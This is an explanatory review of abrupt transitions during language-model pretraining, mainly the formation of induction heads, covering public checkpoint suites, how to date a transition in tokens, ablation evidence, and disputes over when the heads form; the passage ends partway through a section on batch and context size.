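# Naturally occurring transitions with verified mechanisms in pretrained language models

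## What is a natural transition, and which models let us observe one?

A transition is a large change in a language model's behaviour or internal structure within a short stretch of training. Models learn most things gradually, but researchers have found a few abilities that appear almost at once. For two of these, they also know which parts of the network produce the ability. One transition is the formation of induction heads, components that let a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. The other is the appearance of syntactic attention heads, which link a word to its grammatical partners. Both are natural, meaning that they arise in ordinary training on real text without anyone planting them.

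### How a language model trains

A language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, uses a large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the training program has the model predict tokens in a batch of text, then adjusts the parameters to make those predictions slightly better. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. It is the average, over tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports a loss of 3.73 after 1,000 steps and 2.68 after 10,000 for Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters. These losses mean that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 2.4 percent after 1,000 steps and about 6.9 percent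 after 10,000.

Researchers who study this process afterwards have only checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at particular steps. To see what happened between two checkpoints, someone has to run the training again.

GPT-style models predict the next token at every position, using only the text so far. BERT-style models predict only the tokens hidden from them, using the text on both sides, so they make far fewer predictions from the same amount of text. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues hid each token with a probability of 15 percent when training their BERT-style models.

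Both kinds are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. For every token, a head distributes a fixed total of attention over the tokens it can see, copies information from them in proportion, and passes the result to later layers. Pythia-160M has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers can see which tokens a head attends to. They can also ablate the head, by removing its output or replacing it with an average, and measure what gets worse.

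### What counts as a transition

Chen and colleagues turned "sudden" into a formula. Take some measurement f, such as a score on a grammar test, at training step t and at a distance Δ on either side. The break is the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

The first bracket is the gain over the next Δ steps and the second is the gain over the previous Δ steps, so the break is the point where the curve bends upward most sharply. If accuracy is 52, 53 and 70 percent at three evenly spaced checkpoints, the formula gives 17 − 1 = 16 for the middle one. The formula alone can't test for a sudden change, because every curve has a sharpest bend somewhere and the formula returns a break even when nothing sudden happened. Whether the change was large and quick has to be judged separately. The choice of f also matters, because a pass-or-fail measure such as accuracy can make steady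 improvement look abrupt. Chen and colleagues checked for this, and their breaks persisted when they switched to continuous measures.

A detector is a method that flags transitions in a training trajectory without being given a description of the mechanism. Toy tasks are a natural place to develop one, because a small network trained only on addition modulo a prime has one thing to learn, and researchers can tell when it has learned it. A model trained on real text learns many abilities at once, and the loss averages over all of them, which can hide a large change in one. Dahiya and Blondin tested Pythia models on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, where the correct recipient is Mary. Early in training, the 160M model chose John, the repeated name, more often than not, and its accuracy fell to about 32 percent. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling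 smoothly through the same steps.

An abrupt change in the loss also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has gained a new ability. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared fifty training runs and saw loss spikes in two, which also stood out for their final accuracy. If a detector raises an alarm at step 1,500 on real text, the cause could therefore be a new ability, a training fault or noise. Researchers can tell whether the alarm is correct only if they already know of a mechanism that formed around that step.

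A usable case needs four things: a change in behaviour, an identified mechanism, causal evidence that connects them, and a date. The causal evidence is the hardest to get. Chen and colleagues point out that inspecting a finished model can turn up structures that are only by-products of training. Ablating parts of a finished model is better, but it shows what the model needs now, which may differ from what it needed during learning. They had reason for doubt because the strength of syntactic attention did not correlate with the models' abilities across runs with different seeds.

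### Public checkpoint suites

The date we give a transition depends on which checkpoints exist. Few developers publish checkpoints, and fewer publish early ones. Pythia (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) is the suite built most deliberately for this kind of study. It contains eight sizes of GPT-style model trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the same eight sizes trained again on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Every model on a given copy read the same data in the same order, so differences between sizes cannot come from the data. However, each size had only one run per copy. For the smaller models, PolyPythias adds nine runs per size, each with a different random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the composition of the batches.

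The main public source of intermediate checkpoints for BERT-style models is MultiBERTs. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT-base with different seeds and kept intermediate checkpoints for five. They saved 28 per run, one every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and then one every 100,000 steps up to 2 million. Google also provides a step-0 checkpoint on a separate page, *MultiBERTs, Intermediate Checkpoint*.

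Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021) retrained two sizes of GPT-2 with five seeds each, saving 610 checkpoints per run. It at first published only a small subset because the full set took up 22 terabytes. The ten runs are now on a public model hub, and its README lists the checkpoint schedule. These runs should be used more. Their checkpoints start at step 10 and are far denser than Pythia's between steps 100 and 2,000, although *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes Pythia as the only available family with early enough checkpoints for studying induction heads.

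The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes checkpoints of its larger OLMo models. Its *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* describes one for every 1,000 steps, and its *OLMoE* announcement reports 244 for a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token. Ai2 reran the beginning of OLMo 2 1B's training to supply more early checkpoints, according to *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. The densest Pythia trajectory also comes from a retraining, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) saved a checkpoint every 50 steps through part of early training because they found the official spacing too coarse.

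| Suite | Training text | Sizes (parameters) | Runs | Checkpoints at steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The Pile; a deduplicated copy | Eight, 70M to 12B | 1 per size and copy | 0; 1, 2, 4 … 512; every 1,000 to 143,000 (154 in all) |
| PolyPythias | The Pile | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10 per size, with the original | Same as Pythia |
| Pythia-160M retraining | The Pile, deduplicated | 160M | 1 | Every 10 to 100; every 50 to 3,000; every 200 to 10,000, where the run ends |
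| Stanford GPT-2 | OpenWebText | 124M, 355M | 5 per size | Every 10 to 100; every 50 to 2,000; every 100 to 20,000; every 1,000 to 400,000 |
| MultiBERTs | BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia | BERT-base, 12 layers | 25, of which 5 with intermediate checkpoints | 0; every 20,000 to 200,000; every 100,000 to 2,000,000 |
| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | Dolma | 1B | 1 | Every 1,000, from 1,000 |
| OLMo 2 1B early training | Mostly web text | 1B | 1 partial rerun | Every 1,000, from 0 to 37,000 |
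| OLMoE | OLMoE-mix-0924 | 7B, of which 1B active | 1 | Every 5,000, from 5,000 |

Two sources give different training corpora for OLMo 1B. Ai2's *OLMo 7B 0424 hf* model card lists Dolma, Ai2's own corpus, for the OLMo models as a group. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) lists DCLM instead and attributes differences between OLMo and Pythia to it.

### From steps to tokens, and from tokens to a date

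A step is one batch, and batch sizes differ from suite to suite, so step numbers do not compare directly. Tokens are the better clock. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens per step.

Step 512 therefore comes after about 1.1 billion tokens, step 1,000 after 2.1 billion and step 2,000 after 4.2 billion. The full 143,000 steps come to just under 300 billion. A MultiBERTs batch is much smaller, with 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or 131,072 tokens. The first checkpoint after step 0, at step 20,000, comes after about 2.6 billion tokens, a little more than Pythia's step 1,000. But Sellam and colleagues masked at most 80 tokens per sequence, so by then the model had made at most 0.41 billion predictions. Anyone who compares the two families has to choose whether to match steps, tokens read or predictions made.

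Checkpoint names can give the wrong token count. The sample name on the OLMo 1B card pairs step 1,000 with 4 billion tokens, but Xu's list pairs it with 2 billion. Xu's figure is correct, because the full run used 3.05 trillion tokens over 1,454,000 steps, or about 2.1 million per step.

The dating interval runs from the last checkpoint without a mechanism to the first checkpoint with it. If a certain kind of head is absent from a Pythia model at step 512 and present at step 1,000, it formed between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, and the official checkpoints cannot narrow that further. If it is absent at step 1,000 and present at step 2,000, the interval is 2.1 to 4.2 billion tokens. The retrained Pythia-160M has checkpoints 50 steps apart, which shrinks the interval to about 105 million tokens.

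Relative to the number of tokens seen so far, Pythia's checkpoints date transitions least precisely early in training. Up to step 2,000, each checkpoint comes after about twice as many tokens as the previous one, whereas by step 10,000 the next checkpoint comes after only 10% more. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* places the formation of induction heads between 64 million and 3 billion tokens. This range corresponds to Pythia steps 31 to 1,430, which include six checkpoints.

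Early transitions are harder to observe in larger and newer models because their public checkpoints start later. Xu notes that the earliest public checkpoint comes at 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and at 20 billion for OLMoE. If a mechanism is already present in the first checkpoint, we know only that it formed sometime between the start of training and that checkpoint. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, because OLMo 3 was released without checkpoints from the phase in which they expected rapid learning to begin.

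Researchers also widen the interval when they skip checkpoints to save computing time. Van der Wal and colleagues ran their benchmarks at step 1,000 and next at step 3,000, a gap of 4.2 billion tokens. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples OLMo and LLM360 models roughly every 20 billion tokens. That may be enough to order skills over a long run, but the first 20 billion tokens, which include all the Pythia dates above, fall into a single gap.

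Retraining a model with more frequent checkpoints narrows the interval in which a transition could have occurred, but for a different run. Ai2 warns that its rerun of OLMo 2 1B is not identical to the original, although both began from the same parameters, because large-scale training is not deterministic. Dahiya and Blondin's retrained model differed from the official Pythia-160M by 0.287 in loss at step 1,000, and by no more than 0.056 from step 2,000 on. On their Mary-and-John test, accuracy was lowest at step 2,000 in the official model and at step 2,850 in the retrained one. The official checkpoints around the low point are at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, so if the curve has a single dip, its true minimum could lie anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000, a range that includes 2,850. But if the official run had also reached its minimum at step 2,850, its accuracy would probably be lower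 at step 3,000 than at step 2,000, unless it recovered very fast. The two runs probably did reach their low points at different times, but the official checkpoints are too sparse to confirm it.

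## How do induction heads work, and what shows that they cause the change?

If token B followed token A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely the next time A appears. Researchers write this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It works for any two tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in training, because the head takes the pair from the current text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads form in an abrupt transition early in training, and that they may produce most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to predict better as it sees more of a text. Later work supports their account of the copying and the transition but has considerably narrowed the claim about in-context learning.

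### The circuit on a short sequence

Olsson and colleagues used the opening of the first Harry Potter book as a test passage. Their models' tokenizer splits "The Dursleys" into the four tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". When a model reaches "urs" for the second time, A is "urs" and B is "leys".

Every token has a vector, a list of numbers that passes up through the layers and that heads read and add to. To decide where to attend, a head computes a query from the current token's vector and a key from the vector of each token it can attend to. It attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. The head then combines values from those tokens and adds the result to the current token's vector.

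Two heads in different layers produce the prediction:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends, at every position, to the token just before. It copies that token's identity into the current vector, so the vector at the first "leys" now also contains the information that "urs" came before it.
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer computes its query from "urs". Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "leys" encodes "preceded by urs". Query and key match, and the head attends to "leys".
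3. The induction head copies the identity of "leys" into the current vector. This raises the logit of "leys", the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

The match depends on the token before "leys", and the copy depends on "leys" itself.

This is also why a model normally needs at least two layers to form induction heads. A head's attention from one token to another depends only on the vectors of those two tokens. In the first layer, the vector at "leys" contains nothing about its neighbour, so a first-layer head cannot distinguish a "leys" that followed "urs" from one that followed something else. One-layer models develop simpler copying heads, which make tokens from earlier in the text more likely, regardless of what preceded them. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* notes that, in theory, a single layer is enough if the vectors are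 exponentially longer.

Some models may use different wiring for the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a mechanism in GPT-2 in which an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their positions. The induction head then shifts those positions forward by one and attends to the tokens there. Because the team could not analyse the wiring of larger models in this way, they defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token last time and raises its logit.

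The same group had already worked out how one induction head works from the parameters of a two-layer model. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a replication in two-layer models. His group replaced a head's attention weights with an idealized pattern and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the loss difference. For the induction head, attending to the first token of the text and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches recovered about 65 percent, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10. About a quarter of the induction head's effect therefore came from something else.

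### How researchers measure it

The prefix-matching score measures the match. Take s random tokens and repeat the sequence once, giving 2s tokens. For a head h, the score is

PS(h) = (1/s) · Σ α(s + i → i + 1), summed over i = 1, …, s,

where α(p → q) is the share of its attention that the head at position p gives to position q. With s = 50, position 51 holds the same token as position 1, so the formula counts the attention from position 51 to position 2. A perfect induction head scores 1. The tokens are random so that no knowledge of English can help, and attention to the right place can only come from the repetition. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, against about 0.011 for a random head.

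A head could attend to the right token without copying it, so researchers also measure copying with a method called logit attribution. They multiply the head's output by the matrices that turn a vector into logits, which shows how much the head by itself raises or lowers each token's logit. They then subtract the average, discard the negative values, and compute what share of the remaining increase goes to the token the head attends to.

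Logit attribution does not measure what later layers do with a head's output. Olsson and colleagues found a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that attends to the matching word when a sentence reappears in another language. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85, but its copying score, on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.20. They suspected that later layers have to process its output before it becomes a prediction.

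The in-context learning score describes the whole model:

score = (loss at token 500) − (loss at token 50), averaged over many texts.

A model that uses its context predicts token 500 better than token 50, so the score is negative. Several later papers reverse the subtraction so that higher means better, and the scores below omit the sign. A score of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5.

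The score is a poor measure of a model's overall ability. After the transition, it was about 0.4 in nearly every model Olsson and colleagues tested, from two layers up to 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens. The score is the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, so this early advantage cancels out.

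### What changes together

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models. The small models had one to six layers and came in versions with and without MLP layers, the blocks that process each token's vector separately between attention layers. The team trained each small model for 10,000 steps, about 10 billion tokens, and saved 200 snapshots, one every 50 steps. They also analysed six full-scale models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, with 14 or 15 snapshots each, taken at step numbers that doubled each time. They trained each model only once.

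In models with more than one layer, four things changed within the same short window early in training:

- **In-context learning score.** It rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of training.
- **Induction heads.** The prefix-matching scores of some heads climbed abruptly from near zero.
- **Loss.** The curve showed a small bump, the only stretch of training where it was not convex.
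- **Per-token losses.** The team recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens and reduced these vectors to the two directions in which they varied most. Each model's training then traced a path on a flat map, and the path turned sharply in this window.

One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, showed none of the four. On the Harry Potter passage, models that went through the transition got much better at predicting "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and the models now predicted it again. A mechanism that copies continuations should cause this kind of error.

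Coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause, and the paper gives several reasons for caution. With only about 15 snapshots, two changes in a full-scale model can seem simultaneous when they are not. Some other change, such as layers learning to work together in general, might produce both the induction heads and the better predictions. The training schedule might also have caused the transition, which came at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens in the small models, because the learning rate stopped rising at 1.5 billion. But one-layer models had the same schedule and no transition, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation. The small models also showed the same pattern when retrained on a different dataset, made up only of internet books.

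### Moving the transition and removing the heads

To get beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could do the whole job. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

new key at j = σ(α) · (key at j) + (1 − σ(α)) · (key at j − 1).

The model learns α, and σ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is near 0, the key at "leys" is the key of "urs", and the head can make the match without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads cause the improvement, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the transition, and they did. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than unmodified two-layer models.

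This result counts against the improvement coming from layers learning to work together in general, because a one-layer model has no other attention layer to work with. The paper rates it as weak evidence about large models, where other mechanisms that need several heads could form at the same time.

The ablations are more direct evidence. For each head, the team ran the model once and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again with the chosen head's output set to zero, keeping the other heads' attention fixed as recorded. This separates the information a head passes on from its influence on where later heads attend. They did this more than 50,000 times across heads and snapshots.

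In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. Ablating an induction head also pushed the model's per-token losses back toward their pre-transition values. For most other heads, ablation increased the score. The proposed explanation is that a damaged model gets worse at ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens that context can help predict.

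Ablation is unusually reliable in an attention-only model. Apart from a rescaling step, the model's logits are a sum of one contribution from each head and one that depends only on the current token. That last contribution carries no information from earlier context, so any in-context learning must come from the heads. With MLP layers, the logits are no longer such a simple sum. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP layer just by changing its usual input, which makes the head look important when it isn't. Or an MLP layer may work with either of two heads, so removing one does little damage. The results for small models with MLP layers were less tidy. In the six-layer model, ablating one induction head moved the score in the opposite direction from ablating the others.

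The team ran no ablations on the full-scale models, because the cost of testing every head grows faster than model size. Their own grading reflects this:

| Models | Head ablations? | Induction heads contribute some of the score | Induction heads contribute most of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only, 1–6 layers | Yes | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| With MLP layers, 1–6 layers | Yes | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
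| Full-scale, 13M–13B parameters | No | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Other groups have since ablated induction heads in larger models, so the bottom row is out of date in one respect. Their results strengthen the case that the heads contribute to the score, and also show that the score has little to do with some other kinds of in-context learning.

### Why the change is abrupt

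Each part of the circuit is of little use without the others. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how this affects learning. They used a small synthetic setting in which a two-layer attention-only network classified images of handwritten characters and received no natural language. Each sequence showed two labeled images, followed by a third image from one of the two classes. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network could only find the answer in the context. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 percent for a long time, as it guessed between the two labels in the sequence, and then jumped to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

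The team then repeated the training while clamping parts of the computation, which means fixing them at their ideal values from the start and letting the network learn the rest. They concluded that three sub-circuits have to come together:

- the first-layer heads must attend to the previous token and copy it forward;
- the induction head must match its query to the right key;
- the induction head must copy the label it finds to the output.

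When the network had only the matching or only the copying left to learn, the loss fell along a smooth, roughly exponential curve. The loss dropped abruptly when the network had to learn several parts at once.

A simplified version of the toy model shows why learning starts slowly and then speeds up. Suppose the model has to learn three numbers, a, b and c, whose product is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent increases a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc) · bc. This is about 0.01 if all three numbers start at 0.1, but 0.9, about ninety times as large, if b and c are already 1. The same holds for b and c, so as each number grows, it speeds up learning of the other two.

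The decomposition also explained why the transition came later when the team added image classes or labels. More classes made matching slower to learn, and more labels made copying slower to learn. Earlier work had paid most attention to matching and had often treated copying as easy. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reached a similar picture with an even smaller model, whose behaviour it describes with 19 parameters. Only three grew large, and they correspond to attending to the preceding item, matching the query, and outputting the label. The induction head emerged at least as quickly without the other parameters.

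Singh and colleagues did not clamp anything in a language model, so it is still only a reasonable guess that real pretraining works this way. Their finding that induction heads can be redundant is more immediately useful. Several second-layer heads became induction heads, and removing any one of them except the strongest made almost no difference. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points, though that head alone reached about 98 percent. An experiment that removes one head at a time can therefore miss heads that are fully able to do the task.

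*Reading Without a Reader* ablated only the single best induction head in each model. This reduced copying clearly more than ablating random heads did in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, but the difference was borderline in Pythia-410M and weak or not significant in GPT-2 models. Back-up heads may explain the weak results. MLP layers also played a role in these experiments. In Pythia-70M, removing the MLP block in the same layer as the head reduced the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for removing the head. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) found that removing heads with high induction scores made language models worse at repeating a list in order, while removing random heads did less harm.

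### Do induction heads drive most in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues used "in-context learning" to mean that loss falls as the context grows, but most researchers use it to mean few-shot learning, where a prompt shows a few solved examples and the model applies the pattern to a new case. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should continue with "Cairo". Literal copying cannot produce this answer because "Cairo" is not in the prompt.

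Olsson and colleagues thought induction heads might handle such cases too, by matching and copying similar items rather than identical ones. Besides the translation head, they showed a head in the 13-billion-parameter model working on a task where, for example, a month and an animal are labelled 0, and a colour and a fruit are labelled 3. The head gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier examples of the correct category. They hand-picked these examples, which make the wider claim plausible but can't show how much in-context learning works this way.

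In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the claim by comparing induction heads with a rival candidate, function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts for the same task. The more this restored the correct answer, the higher the head's function vector score.

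The tests covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythias, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. The top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function vector score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function vector scores.

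That correlation complicates any ablation. Yin and Steinhardt removed 1 to 20 percent of a model's heads (roughly 10 to 205 of the 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B) by replacing each head's output with its average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing the top induction heads lowered accuracy, but removing function vector heads lowered it more. When they repeated the test but spared the top 2 percent of function vector heads, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage, and the gap between the two kinds of head widened with model size. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, the two kinds mattered about equally.

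Although induction heads seem nearly irrelevant to few-shot accuracy, they do matter for the loss-based score, on which Olsson and colleagues based their argument. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this score more than removing function vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew.

In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither kind of head affected the score more than random heads did. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Olsson and colleagues, in whose small models induction heads accounted for nearly all of the score. The two studies differ in architecture and ablation method, and nobody seems to have worked out which difference is responsible. Olsson and colleagues studied models with up to 13 billion parameters and ran ablations on models with up to six layers, with and without MLP layers, although Yin and Steinhardt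 describe the study as one of attention-only models with one to three layers. Yin and Steinhardt are right that its causal evidence came only from small models.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three 3-billion-parameter models. One was an ordinary transformer, one started with four layers and grew by duplicating them, and one applied a single block of layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads hurt the loss-based score more.

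The position-by-position results help explain why. Removing function vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount at early and late positions, while removing induction heads did more harm as the context grew. The score subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so damage that is about equal at both barely changes it. In the ordinary model, function vector heads remained more important than induction heads for predicting late tokens, even though the score suggested otherwise. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads, including for few-shot tasks, so how much a model relies on each kind of head depends partly on how developers build it.

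Ablating heads in a fully trained model can't show whether induction heads were a necessary stage in its training. Yin and Steinhardt followed the heads through eight checkpoints of each Pythia model and found that induction heads appeared early and function vector heads much later. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads first had high induction scores, which then declined. They saw no head make the opposite change. Few-shot accuracy began a gradual rise at about the time induction heads appeared. They speculated that induction helps models develop the more complex function vector mechanism, and suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

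Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to running that test. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the Pile with Pythia's settings. For one, they removed from the loss every token that completes a pair already seen in the context. When "leys" follows "urs" for the second time, for example, the model's prediction of "leys" doesn't count toward the loss. These tokens, which copying can help predict, made up 31.7 percent of the total.

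The model trained this way had no abrupt transition. Its induction behaviour developed gradually, and only one of its 128 heads ever passed a prefix-matching score of 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. By the end of training, its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66 percent lower. A control model, trained with the same number of tokens removed at random, repeated random sequences with 93.5 percent accuracy after 5,000 steps. At that point the ordinary model reached 93.7 percent and the model without credit for copying only 13.3 percent. The reward for copying, rather than the amount of training signal, therefore drives the transition. This is causal evidence on real text at a scale where Olsson and colleagues had only correlations.

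The modified model could still do few-shot learning. On 34 tasks whose answers the model cannot get by copying a pattern from the prompt, it scored 19.5 percent and the ordinary model scored 20.6 percent. In some of these tasks, the correct answer happens to appear among the examples. On prompts where it did not, the modified model scored higher than the ordinary one, 22.1 percent to 15.1 percent. The two models acquired few-shot learning at similar points in training, and function vector heads still formed in the modified model.

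The modified model kept a few weak induction heads, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a little induction helps. The accuracies, near 20 percent, are low, and the main comparison uses only one seed, though two supplementary runs and a check on a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that few-shot learning needs the abrupt transition.

Şahin and colleagues also recomputed the loss-based score using only positions where copying an earlier pair could not give the right token. The ordinary model showed no sudden improvement at those positions. The jump that Olsson and colleagues took to be the start of in-context learning therefore mostly reflects the model learning to copy.

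The match-and-copy mechanism is well verified. Researchers have traced it in the parameters of small models, moved the transition by changing the architecture, and prevented it by removing the reward for copying. Ablations in models with up to several billion parameters also show that induction heads help predict later tokens. They don't show that these heads supply most of the benefit in large models, where the same experiments point to function vector heads as the main source of few-shot ability. The transition is therefore best identified by a change in prefix-matching scores or in the accuracy of repeating random tokens. Few-shot accuracy is a poor sign because it keeps rising long after induction heads have formed.

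## When do induction heads form, and do the dates agree?

Published dates for the formation of induction heads range from 64 million to 23 billion training tokens. Some of this spread is real, because models trained on more tokens per update form the heads after more total tokens. The rest comes from how researchers define the date and how far apart their checkpoints are. Once we allow for these effects, the dates for Pythia agree well, but those for OLMo are still in dispute.

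The best-known date for the formation of induction heads is 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, from Olsson and colleagues (2022). The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives this date. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025), a study of how well models predict human reading times, puts it at 64 million tokens for small GPT-2 models and about 2 billion for Pythia. Xu found at least three strong induction heads by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 20 billion in OLMoE and 23 billion in OLMo 1B. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Nathan Schneider, ICML 2026) gives a general formula based on the batch size and the context size, which is the number of tokens in each training sequence.

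| Source | Models | What marks the date | Published date (tokens) | What the checkpoints allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Two or more layers, up to 13B parameters | In-context learning score rises fastest | 2.5 to 5 billion; elsewhere 1 to 3 billion for small models | Snapshots 0.05 billion apart in small models, doubling in large ones |
| Aoyama and Wilcox | Two-layer GPT-2 | Best prefix-matching score passes a threshold | 64 million | 32 to 64 million |
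| Aoyama and Wilcox | Pythia 70M, 160M, 410M | Same | About 2 billion | 1.1 to 2.1 billion |
| *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* | Pythia 70M to 6.9B | Best prefix-matching score starts to climb | About 0.8 billion, from the formula | 0.5 to 1.1 billion |
| Xu | Pythia 1B | Three heads pass a threshold | About 6 billion | 1.1 to 6.3 billion |
| Xu | OLMo 1B | Same | 23 billion | 10 to 23 billion |
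| Xu | OLMoE | Same | 20 billion | Any time up to 20 billion |

### What the dates mark

Olsson and colleagues chose their window from the slope of the in-context learning score, so it marks when the model's predictions improved fastest. They give a second window, 1 to 3 billion tokens, for the small models. The two windows overlap only between 2.5 and 3 billion tokens, and Olsson and colleagues don't reconcile them.

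Aoyama and Wilcox dated the formation of induction heads to the first checkpoint at which the best head's prefix-matching score exceeded a fixed threshold. In the later paper with Schneider, they fitted three straight segments to the score: a flat stretch near zero, a steep climb and a plateau. They used the point where the flat stretch meets the climb as the date. This is the start of the change, whereas the score crosses a threshold partway up the climb.

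The same curve can give dates that differ by a factor of four, depending on how the date is defined. Suppose the best head in a Pythia model scores 0.02 at step 512, 0.45 at step 1,000 and 0.80 at step 2,000. The first knot is at about step 512, or 1.1 billion tokens, and the steepest rise is between steps 512 and 1,000. A threshold of 0.4 gives step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, but a threshold of 0.5 gives step 2,000, or 4.2 billion.

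The date also depends on the measurement. Schneider's team tracked prefix matching, copying, and how well the model continues a repeated random sequence. All of these changed abruptly at around the same time, but the accuracy of the continuations rose slightly later than the rest. Accuracy counts only whether the correct token ranks first, so it stays at zero even when the model has learned enough to move that token from last place among 50,257 to second.

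### What the checkpoints allow

Only one official Pythia checkpoint, step 2,000, falls inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and a single snapshot can't show a rise. The checkpoints on either side are at 2.1 and 6.3 billion. Olsson and colleagues had a similar problem with their full-scale models, most of which had snapshots at 1.1, 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens.

Coarse checkpoint spacing always makes a threshold date later. The date Aoyama and Wilcox give for Pythia, 2 billion tokens, is step 1,000, and the checkpoint before it is step 512, at 1.1 billion. Xu's date of 6 billion tokens is step 3,000. Official checkpoints exist at steps 1,000 and 2,000, but Xu's main comparison skips from step 512 to step 3,000.

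*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained Pythia-14M and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. These checkpoints show the scores of the future induction heads rising while other heads stayed inactive. As with other retrainings, the date the induction heads formed applies only to the new run, which used the same text in a different order.

### How batch size and context size move the date

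Differences in definitions and checkpoints can't explain why small GPT-2 models formed induction heads after about one-thirtieth as many training tokens as Pythia. To find out why, Schneider's team trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on one billion tokens of English web text from the CC100 corpus. Most had two layers and 50 million parameters, and others had 125 million or 350 million parameters. Each run had 30 checkpoints. The team varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences with the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, then varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens with the batch fixed at 16 sequences.

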